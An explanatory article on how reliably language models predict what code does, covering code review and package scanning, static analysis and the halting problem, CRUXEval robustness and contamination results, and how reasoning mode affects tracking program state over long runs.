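# How reliably language models judge what code will do

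## Three ways to find out what a program does

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read a program's source code and predict what the program will do. Companies now use these predictions to decide whether to accept a change to their software or trust a package from the internet, often before anyone has run the code. Researchers have measured how accurate the predictions are on tasks ranging from predicting the result of a five-line function to judging a whole codebase.

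In code review, a model comments on a proposed change (a pull request) before programmers merge it into the shared code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that the company runs on nearly all of its own pull requests. Each review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, and a person still approves the change. Patch acceptance is the narrower decision of whether a change, now often written by another model, does its job. In OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a "critic" model scores a coding agent's work in progress, and a low score stops the attempt or triggers a retry before a human sees the result. Package scanning looks for malicious code in the libraries that programmers download from public registries. In Nextron Systems' *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026), fixed rules cut 114,000 new files and packages a day to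 about 4,600 for a language model to review, and about 100 reach a human analyst. GitHub scans every package version on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and has a person confirm each detection, according to a GitHub engineer quoted in OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning*. Most of these figures come from firms that sell or run the tools.

One can find out what a program does by running it, by analysing its text with fixed rules, or, more recently, by having a language model read it.

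### Running, analysing and reading one function

On December 31, 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players stopped working for a day. Microsoft explained in its *Advisory* (2008) that a bug in the clock driver mishandled the last day of a leap year. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* prints the faulty code, which turns a count of days into a year and a day of that year. In Python, with new names, it looks like this:

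```
def to_date(count):        # count is 1 on January 1, 1980
    year = 1980
    while count > 365:
        if is_leap(year):
            if count > 366:
                count = count - 366
                year = year + 1
        else:
            count = count - 365
            year = year + 1
    return year, count
```

The loop subtracts one year's worth of days at a time until no more than 365 days remain. If the year is a leap year and exactly 366 days remain, the loop repeats forever. It can't end because 366 is more than 365, and it can't subtract anything because in a leap year it subtracts only when more than 366 days remain.

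Running the function shows for certain what it does on one path. With a count of 10,592 it returns day 365 of 2008, which is December 30. With 10,593 it never returns. A tester who did not know where to look would probably miss this bug, since only one day in 1,461 triggers it. A hundred randomly chosen dates would miss it 93% of the time, and a thousand would miss it about half the time. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that a function with finitely many inputs is an exception, because it can be tested on all of them. Testing the Zune function on a century of dates would be easy, since it would take only about 36,500 runs, but a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all.

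Running a program also has practical drawbacks. A malicious package does its harm when it runs, so running it to see what it does may cause the harm the scan should prevent. Using an isolated environment (a sandbox) limits the damage but shows only what the program did there. Much ordinary code is also hard to run because it needs particular libraries, services or data. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to score code, describes self-contained runnable programs with tests as scarce even in curated collections of competition problems.

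Møller and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Static Program Analysis*, define static analysis as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it, and stress that with suitable approximations it can cover all possible executions. On the Zune code, an analyser could list the paths through the loop body and check whether each one changes `count` or `year`. One path changes neither, as a reader named Pedro Vasconcelos observed in a comment under the Princeton CITP post. The analyser could find this path without being given a date that triggers it.

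These approximations can make the analyser's results wrong. If the analyser does not look inside `is_leap`, it must allow for either answer in any year. It then finds the real hang, but it also allows for a hang in 1981, which no run can produce because 1981 was not a leap year. This is called over-approximation, because the analyser covers every behaviour the program has and some that it lacks. When such an analyser finds no path to a failure, none exists, but a failure it does report may be spurious. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, under-approximation, in which every behaviour the analysis reports can occur but the analysis may miss others that can also occur.

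People who build bug finders call an analyser sound if it covers every possible run, so that it never misses a problem of the kind it looks for. (In logic, soundness means that everything provable is true, which for a list of bugs would mean no false alarms. Kalhauge warns students about this clash in *Introduction*, a set of university lecture notes.) Few tools in practical use are sound in the bug finders' sense. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reported that its authors knew of no realistic tool for whole programs without deliberate gaps. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a piece of text as code. An analyser that allowed for everything `eval` might do would produce too many warnings to be useful, so a practical one may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. A clean report from such a tool is good evidence, but it doesn't cover the behaviour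 that the tool is known to ignore.

A language model generates its answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, without running the code or applying proof rules. It can read incomplete code in almost any language, and it can use names, comments and documentation, which most analysers ignore. On the Zune function, a model might point out the hang, or it might say only that the function converts a day count into a date, which is right for 1,460 days out of 1,461. Both answers would sound equally confident. The bug has been public since 2008, so even a correct answer could come from memory rather than analysis.

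*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives a real example of a fluent but wrong answer. Two patches to Django, a Python web framework, were meant to print a year as two digits. One used `format()`. A model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged that the patches would behave identically. It worked through the year 476 as an example and got "76" from both. The rest of its reasoning was sound, but the file defined its own `format()`, which requires a date and crashes on a number.

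People also make such mistakes. The walk-through in the Princeton CITP post gives the day count for December 31, 2008 as 10,592, but by the post's own convention it should be 10,593. With 10,592 the loop ends normally, so running the function would have exposed the mistake.

### One input, every input, and the limits of any judge

"What does `to_date` return for 10,592?" is a question about one input, and running the code answers it. "Does `to_date` return for every count?" is a question about every input. One bad run refutes a claim about every input, but good runs can't prove it unless they cover every possible input. Review and screening mostly depend on questions about every input.

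Even for a single input, running a program shows what it does only if the run ends. An observer who has waited an hour knows only that the program has not stopped yet. In the Zune's case, the observer can tell that the loop will repeat forever, because the program state (the values of all variables) is the same after a pass through the loop as before it. This reasoning does not apply to a loop that keeps changing some variable.

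The halting problem is to find a general method for deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing and others showed in the 1930s that no such method exists. Kalhauge gives the argument in a few lines. Suppose a procedure always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is wrong for this program, so the procedure cannot exist.

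Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a program calls some routine and then deletes a file. It deletes the file only if the routine finishes, so a perfect detector of file deletion would also solve the halting problem. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) lists memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among the properties that the theorem covers. Questions about a program's text alone, such as whether it contains the word `eval`, are still easy to answer.

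Real computers have finite memory, so a program that runs forever must eventually repeat a state, and an observer could in principle wait for the repetition. This is little help in practice because a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

A language model is itself a program, so these theorems apply to it as they do to an analyser, however large the model is. But they rule out only a judge that is right about every program. A judge may still be right about nearly all the programs that people write, or answer "unknown" when it cannot tell. Tools that prove termination have long worked this way, and have handled Windows device drivers among other programs. Kalhauge therefore treats every analysis as a classifier, which should report how confident it is in each finding. The theorems don't establish how often a given judge errs on ordinary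 code, so that has to be measured.

### Reasoning mode and agents

A model can answer a question about code immediately, or it can write out intermediate steps first, in a setting called reasoning mode. For the Zune function with a count of 10,593, the steps might be 28 subtractions, one for each year from 1980 to 2007, ending with 366 days left in 2008. This looks like an execution trace, the ordered record of the steps a run takes, but the model predicts each line, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. He and colleagues note that such intermediate text organises a model's thinking but adds no outside evidence. Sultan and colleagues found that models often judged correctly whether a program would terminate but then failed to supply a valid proof. They collected 20 predictions per program because answers can also change from one attempt to the next.

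A model gets new evidence by using tools. An agent, as defined by He and colleagues, is a model plus a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results. An agent can search a codebase for the definition of an unfamiliar function. In the Django case, an agent told to back each claim with evidence ran such a search, found the local `format()` and reached the right verdict.

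Some agents are not allowed to run the code they judge. Ugare and Chandra let their agents take up to 100 steps and run small Python scripts they had written, but not the project or its tests. OpenAI let its code reviewer see the whole codebase and run code, and reports that this made the reviewer find more real problems and raise fewer false alarms. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the agent had to supply an input that triggered the suspected bug. The harness ran that input, and the model's own statement that it had reproduced the failure did not count. The harness confirmed 293 of 475 suspected null dereferences (attempts to use an object that does not exist).

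An agent that has run the code on an input can report the result instead of predicting it. Scores for a model that only reads code and for an agent with a command line therefore measure different abilities, even if both use the same model.

### How studies score a verdict

To score predictions, researchers need the right answers, known as the ground truth. The most direct way to get them is to run the code. Ugare and Chandra counted two patches as equivalent if the project's tests gave the same results for both. This method is objective, but two patches that it counts as equivalent may still behave differently on an input that no test covers. For questions about every possible input, the ground truth has to come from a proof, from the way someone built the example, or from expert judgement.

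A false positive is a warning about code that is fine, and a false negative is silence about code that is not. Two ratios summarise them:

- precision = correct warnings / all warnings
- recall = correct warnings / all real problems

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 packages are malicious and a scanner flags 40 packages, 8 of them malicious. Its recall is 80%, because it missed 2 of the 10. Its precision is 20%, because 32 of the 40 warnings were false. Its accuracy, the share of all packages it classified correctly, is 96.6%. A scanner that never flags anything would score 99%, so accuracy can be misleading when real problems are rare.

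Higher precision usually means lower recall, and with a language model, changing the wording of the instructions is enough to shift the balance. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher describes how GPT-5 finds many of the real issues in a change when told to list every possible one, but mixes them with many false alarms. Its precision rises and its recall falls when it is told to report only serious bugs it is sure of.

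Published figures for review tools are often based on how programmers responded to the comments rather than on running the code. OpenHands measures its review bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that developers adopted. That score falls when a developer ignores a correct warning and rises when one accepts a needless suggestion. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is evidence of high precision if the engineers checked the findings carefully, but it doesn't measure recall, since nobody can count a bug that neither the tool nor a colleague has noticed.

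## Predicting the result of a single short run

Output prediction means stating the exact result of a program on a given input without running it. Researchers can easily score thousands of predictions by running the code. Few people need a model to do this, but the scores matter because broader judgements, such as whether a change breaks something, depend on many small predictions of this kind.

The usual test is CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. To make it, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) gave Code Llama 34B, a code-writing model of the time, the names of 69 built-in operations on text, lists and dictionaries. The model wrote 102,000 functions that use these operations, with sample inputs, and the researchers ran the functions to get the right answers. They then filtered out whatever a good programmer could not work out mentally in about a minute,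 which removed decimal numbers, all but the simplest arithmetic, and any run that ends in an error. They drew the 800 functions at random from the rest.

One of their examples, with new names, looks like this:

```
def f(word):
    word = word.rstrip("a")    # remove any a's from the end
    word = word.rstrip("e")    # then remove any e's from the end
    return word
```

For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing, because the text ends in "e". The second step removes both e's and leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered "xxxx", the result of doing the two steps in the opposite order. CRUXEval also tests input prediction, in which the model is given the output and can answer with any input that produces it. GPT-4 correctly proposed "xxxxaae" as an input that gives "xxxxaa".

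In 2024 GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it had to answer at once, and about 82% when the prompt asked it to work step by step. It predicted 67% of the inputs correctly without steps and 75% with them. The best open model (one that anyone can download) predicted 44% of the outputs without steps. GPT-4 gave a wrong output in all ten attempts on 54 functions, even with steps. One function that it consistently got wrong returns one message for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and another for everything else, and GPT-4 put 6,173 in the first group.

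Being better at writing code did not always make a model better at predicting what code does. Gu and colleagues compared Code Llama with WizardCoder, a version of it that other developers had trained further on coding exercises. WizardCoder scored about 20 points higher on a test of writing short functions, but no better on CRUXEval. Meta later found the reverse while training its Code World Model, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). Adding execution traces to a small version's training data raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its success rate at fixing real bugs stayed at about 18.5%.

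Scores on CRUXEval have since risen close to the maximum. In early 2025, Guan, Yuan and colleagues measured 65.8% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*. In tests published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both reached 99.2%, or about six wrong answers on 800 functions, so the original test can no longer separate the best models. It also covers only Python. A translated version, CRUXEval-X, adds 19 other languages, and models trained on Python often do poorly on them, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

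### New inputs for the same functions

A model could score 99% because it follows code almost without error, or because it has learned these particular 800 questions. The paper that reported the 2026 scores tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the inputs. It used 684 of the functions, with ten altered inputs for each, and suited the changes to the kind of data (a number, a piece of text, a list). It tested 14 models on these inputs, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The prompt was CRUXEval's own, which asks only for the answer.

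| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Functions right on every input | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.16% | 94% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points on the altered inputs, while GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did as well on them as on the originals. The open DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning, were also fairly stable but scored much lower, between 38% and 67% across all the tests in the experiment.

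The fourth column uses a stricter measure, which gives credit for a function only if the model gets every input right:

- share fully right = functions with every prediction correct / all functions

This measure is closer to what a reviewer wants to know, since a model can be right about code on nine inputs and still miss a bug that appears on the tenth. It also shows how errors are distributed. If a model is right on each input with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it is right on all n inputs with probability p^n. For GPT-5 Nano and ten inputs, that is 0.966^10, or about 71% (68% if the original input counts as an eleventh). GPT-5 Nano was in fact right on every input for 566 of 684 functions, or 82.75%, so its errors cluster in certain functions. It gave about 230 wrong answers on the altered inputs, and these fell in at most 118 functions, compared with about 200 if they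 had been scattered at random.

GPT-5.2's errors cluster even more. It gave about 1,400 wrong answers in at most 300 functions, an average of nearly five out of ten for each of those functions. If the errors had been spread at random, they would have affected nine in ten functions. So when the model makes one wrong prediction for a function, its other predictions for that function are more likely to be wrong too. A correct prediction is only weak evidence that the model will be right about the function's other inputs.

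Branching accounts for some of the difficulty. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision (a test in an `if` or a loop) and 34% on runs with more than 27. The relation was weak, though, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy tended to rise with the number of decisions.

### New names and structure for the same behaviour

In a second test, the researchers kept the inputs the same but rewrote each program in two ways, once with new variable names and once with a different structure. Both versions behaved exactly like the original.

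| Model | Original program | Renamed variables | Rewritten structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.2 again stands out. Renaming lowered the 14 models' scores by 4.3 points on average, but by only 2.8 points without GPT-5.2. Rewriting had mixed effects on the open models. Nvidia's Nemotron 14B dropped from 68.6% to 57.9%, while the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model did not drop.

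Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier with ten older models. Neutral names such as `var1` lowered the scores of the seven models trained to follow instructions by less than three points each. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that a function would return a list when a variable was called `lists`, but predicted a single number when the same variable was called `var1`.

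Rewriting constants lowered scores much more. When Guan and colleagues replaced numbers with simple arithmetic, such as 5 with `7 - 2`, DeepSeek V3's score dropped from 65.8% to 46.7%. This comparison probably overstates the effect. Only 455 of the 800 functions contain a number that the method can replace, and the researchers compared the score on those with the original score on all 800. If those 455 were harder to begin with, the rewriting didn't cause all of the drop. The added arithmetic also gives the model a little more to calculate.

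### Runs that end in an error

Some altered inputs made the functions fail. Python then stops the run and reports an exception, whose type describes the problem. An `IndexError`, for example, means that the code asked for the fifth item of a list with only three. The robustness researchers collected 834 inputs with this kind of outcome, including 36 that sent a function into an infinite loop, and asked three of the models to predict it. They tried four versions of the prompt:

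| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval's original | 72.0% | 14.8% | 48.6% |
| With advice to track types | 73.5% | 15.6% | 81.9% |
| With a mention of exceptions | 88.5% | 80.6% | 98.2% |
| With both | 89.9% | 81.3% | 98.9% |

CRUXEval contains no runs that fail, so the original prompt never mentions exceptions. It asks for a value, and both of its worked examples return one. GPT-5.2 seems to have taken this literally and gave a value even when the code would have crashed. Adding one instruction and one example of a failing run raised its score from 15% to 81%, about the same as its score on altered inputs that run normally. So the 15% is mostly due to the prompt. A programmer who asks a model only what a function returns may get a plausible value for a call that would crash.

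The most common exception was `TypeError`, which Python raises when an operation gets the wrong kind of data, such as a number where it needs text. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted 5% of these, Gemini 3 Pro 28% and GPT-5 Nano 56%. All three did far better on `KeyError`, which means a dictionary has no entry under the requested name. Even GPT-5.2 was right 83% of the time on these.

Mentioning exceptions made one model less accurate on ordinary runs. The researchers tried the longest prompt on these runs too, and GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did as well as before or slightly better. But GPT-5.2's accuracy over all original and altered inputs fell from 81.4% to 76.0%. In about 4% of cases, it predicted an exception where it had previously given the right value.

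Older open models predicted exceptions poorly even when given a list of the possible types. *ThrowBench* (2025) reports F1 scores from 19 to 38 out of 100 for six models with 7 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). F1 combines precision and recall into one figure.

Newer models still miss many failures in real software. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, ran tests from popular Python projects before and after programmers fixed a bug. They gave each model a test and the library code it executes, and asked whether the test would pass.

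| Model | Precision on failures | Recall on failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.9% | 23.5% |

When these models predicted a failure, they were usually right, but all except GPT-5.5 missed most of the failing tests. The prompt listed "failed" and "error" among the possible answers, so it can't fully explain the misses. Bogomolov and Zharov suspect that models rely more on what the names and comments suggest the code does than on what it actually does. The task was also demanding because a model had to estimate the test's memory use and running time and rank the slowest lines in the same answer. Even the best running-time estimates, from GPT-5.4, were typically off by a factor of about four.

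### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on the original CRUXEval and about 20 points worse after every change. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model from the same company, held up much better. The robustness researchers suggest that GPT-5 Nano's training may have been better regularised, which would have kept it from fitting individual examples too closely. The settings could also explain the difference.

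The researchers used each company's default settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives that model's default reasoning effort as "none". The guide advises developers who keep this setting to ask the model to outline its steps first, but CRUXEval's prompt forbids any extra text. Models released before GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5 Nano, use medium reasoning by default, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the default for Gemini 3 Pro as high. Judging by these defaults, GPT-5.2 probably answered immediately, while the other two models worked through the code first. That would explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than a much smaller model on altered inputs.

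It would not explain the 99% on the original questions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 scored 63% and 66% without intermediate steps. A newer model might well reach 76% or 80% without them, but 99% would be surprising. The extra 20 points may come from benchmark contamination, where test questions, and perhaps their answers, were in the training data. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 31, 2025.

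The prompt experiment supports this reading. With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 76.0% on the altered inputs, but from 99.1% to 76.2% on the original ones. If the model had been working out its answers in both cases, the new wording should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount in each. The loss was almost entirely on the published questions, which suggests that the model partly recognised them and that even a change in the instructions disrupted this recognition. GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% whether the inputs, names, structure or prompt were new, and this is probably its real level without reasoning. These results don't prove contamination, because an accidental difference in settings between the runs could produce the same pattern. Repeating the tests with reasoning switched on and off would help to rule that out.

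Deliberate contamination has produced similar results. Guan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on the CRUXEval questions themselves for 20 passes. Its score roughly tripled, but the training made almost no difference on versions with rewritten loops, constants and names. In an earlier, milder test, Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on about 140,000 examples, half of which used functions from the benchmark with other inputs. Its accuracy rose but levelled off below 70%. Seeing the exact question seems to help far more than seeing the same function with a different input, and GPT-5.2 shows the same gap.

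Rewriting the test questions does not always remove the advantage of having trained on them. *RustMizan* (2026) trained several open models on a leaked set of security flaws in code written in Rust, then tested them on rewritten versions. When the models had to point to the faulty lines, rewriting removed up to 71 points of the inflated score. When they only had to say whether the code had a flaw, the contaminated Qwen models still scored high. A model can carry over a yes-or-no answer from a half-remembered example more easily than the exact location of a flaw.

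Contamination matters less for Gemini 3 Pro. It may also have seen CRUXEval in training, but it scored 99.4% on inputs that the researchers had just generated, which memorised answers can't explain.

### Newer models and longer programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* covers more recent models and harder code. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly programming contest solutions, plus textbook algorithms and one library routine. The researchers built a shorter and a longer input for each case and switched off all tools so the models could not run anything. In one case, the program's main loop repeats five times on the shorter input, 00110, and the right answer is 9.

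| Model | Shorter input, high reasoning | Shorter input, reasoning off or minimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 12.2% |

The reasoning setting made more difference than the choice of model. Qwen3.8-27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 36 points when Qwen was allowed to reason and GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed almost no reasoning. This makes it more plausible that the default setting lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy. A model's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the reasoning setting is reported with it. A tool that turns reasoning off to save time or money may get less than half the accuracy its model has shown elsewhere.

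A single routine lowers the best scores on the shorter inputs. Thirty of the 400 cases use this heavily branched code from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and almost every prediction about it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro got all 30 wrong but 366 of the other 370 right, and GPT-5.6 Sol made at most four mistakes on those 370. With reasoning on, both models were thus right about 99% of the time on contest and textbook programs, many of them much longer than CRUXEval's functions. On the longer inputs to the same programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score dropped to 77%.

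## Keeping track of values through long runs

To follow a run, a model has to work out which line executes next, apply it to the program state, and carry all the other values forward unchanged. A run of a thousand steps gives it many more chances to make a mistake than a run of five.

The October 2026 benchmark *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tests this with longer runs and with questions about the program state. One of its programs reads a string of zeros and ones. It uses NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The program counts the unbroken stretches of the string that yield 1 when NAND combines their digits from left to right. Slightly shortened and with new names, its main loop looks like this:

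```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in text:
    if digit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total = total + ones
```

Here `zeros` and `ones` hold the number of stretches that end at the current digit and yield 0 or 1. On the input 00110, the state changes as follows:

| Digit | `zeros` | `ones` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
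| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Each row depends on the row above it, so if a model wrote 3 instead of 2 for `ones` at the third digit and made no other mistake, it would finish with 11 instead of 9.

### Four questions about each case

The researchers asked four questions about each case. Two ask for the program's output, one on the shorter input and one on the longer. The other two use the longer input and ask for the values of certain variables, once at a checkpoint inside the loop and once just after the loop ends. For the NAND program, the questions and answers are:

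| Question | Input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter input | 00110 | 9 |
| Output, longer input | "01" repeated 501 times | 251,502 |
| State inside the loop | the same, after 501 of 1,002 passes | `total` 63,250, `ones` 500 |
| State after the loop | the same, after all 1,002 passes | `total` 251,502, `ones` 2 |

For the questions about state, the researchers added lines to the program that print the variables at the checkpoint and then stop the run. They tested four models in seven settings and asked each question in a fresh session. Of the 11,200 requests, 49 got no response, and nearly all of those were sent to GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting.

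| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter input | Output, longer input | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
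| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With high reasoning, the four models score within 11 points of each other on the shorter inputs but differ by up to 49 points on the state inside the loop. A test that used only short runs would make Qwen3.8-27B look almost as good as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scores in the last column are surprisingly low. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 71% of the outputs right but only 40% of the states after the loop, even though a state can contain little more than the output. In the NAND program, for example, it consists of the final output and one other number. One reason for the gap may be that a state answer counts only if every value in it is correct. Another may be that a model can recognise a contest problem and work out its answer by some other method, which wouldn't reveal the values of this program's temporary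 variables. We can't tell from the scores how much each of these contributes.

The models failed almost completely on the routine from the NetworkX library, which finds the lowest-cost way to send goods through a network. Its 30 inputs gave 120 questions per setting. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of them right, none of them about state, and the other six settings got none right. Without this routine, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 82% on the longer inputs and about 70% on the two state questions. The routine has many branches, but some contest programs in the benchmark have more, and the researchers found no consistent link between branching and errors. Strict scoring explains few of the failures, since only five rejected answers would have passed if the researchers had ignored spaces and line breaks at the ends. One routine isn't enough to tell whether library code in general is this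 hard.

### What reasoning mode adds

Three models ran both with high reasoning and with little or none. Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.8% with reasoning and 8.6% without, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 39.4% with and 6.3% without. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro got three of 800 questions about state right, and Qwen3.8-27B got none. The sizes of these gaps can't be compared between models, because each company defines its own reasoning settings and the researchers could not see how much computation each setting used.

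A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so if it has to answer at once, it must work through the whole run within that limit. Writing out the steps lets it record the program's state in its own text and read it back.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how well models keep track of values on a task that needs no understanding of code. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and asked for the sum of the numbers for a series of words. They then searched for the longest series the model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, got beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached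 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Reasoning also changes the kind of mistakes that models make. The October benchmark includes 2,397 pairs of predictions, each made by one model setting for a shorter and a longer input to the same Python program. In the settings with high reasoning, 339 pairs were right on the shorter input and wrong on the longer one, and only 26 were the reverse. In the other settings, the counts were 189 and 121. If the models in those other settings had been following the runs, they would rarely have failed on the shorter run and succeeded on the longer one. Many of their correct answers were probably good guesses, which are easier to make when a program can print only a few different things.

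### Do small errors compound?

A common argument holds that language models can't be trusted on long runs because small errors add up. If the errors are independent, the formula p^n from the previous section applies, with p now the accuracy per step and n the number of steps. At 99.9% per step, a model would get the NAND program's 5 steps right 99.5% of the time, but its 1,002 steps only 37% of the time. The same formula gives the number of steps that a model can complete without error half the time:

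- n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, 6,931. Sinha and colleagues point out that an improvement too small to notice on short tests can therefore make a model reliable on runs ten times as long.

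The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models the words one at a time and asking for the new total after each, and found that the error rate per turn rose as the task went on. Almost all the models got the first total right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

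To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own. When all of these were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more of them were wrong, the more mistakes the models made afterwards, even though each new answer was scored only on whether the latest addition was right. The models seem to have continued the pattern of errors in the conversation. But for Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. A constant error rate is therefore a poor description of models that answer directly, but a better one of models that reason.

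Errors are also spread unevenly over the steps. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, found them concentrated on a few hard steps. This unevenness can make a model more or less accurate than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 steps on average, so the formula predicts that it will get a 1,000-step run right 37% of the time. If the errors all fall on two steps that each fail half the time, it gets the run right only 25% of the time. But if the errors all fall in one program out of ten, it gets the other nine right every time. GPT-5.2's mistakes on CRUXEval clustered in certain functions in this way.

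The formula also assumes that the model carries out every step, which is often unnecessary. On the NAND program's longer input, `total` is 2 after the first "01", then 6, 12, 20 and 30. After k pairs it is k × (k + 1), so the input's 501 pairs give an output of 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that uses this pattern needs about ten steps and one multiplication. The checkpoint inside the loop takes slightly more work because it falls in the middle of a pair. After 250 pairs `total` is 62,750, and the next digit adds 500.

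Knowing such a shortcut does not guarantee a correct answer, however. In a small side experiment for the October benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a fact about each of 12 difficult programs with long runs, such as a formula for how a value changes from one pass to the next. The facts had been checked against the code. With three attempts per program, the model got 24 of 36 answers right without the facts and 26 with them. When it also had to show its working, it got 24 right with or without the facts. Some of its answers stated the formula correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a number. Twelve programs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the facts.

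### What makes the longer inputs harder

On Python programs, the models with high reasoning were 23 points less accurate on the longer inputs than on the shorter ones. The code was the same, but besides changing the number of steps, the longer inputs could send the program down different branches and often produced bigger numbers and longer outputs. In the NAND program, for example, the answer grows from one digit to six.

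The researchers tried to separate these influences statistically, using 8,721 predictions about 313 Python programs. They controlled for differences between the models, the collections of programs and the four questions. Doubling the number of steps raised the odds of an error by 5%, and doubling the largest amount of data the program held at once raised them by 2%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

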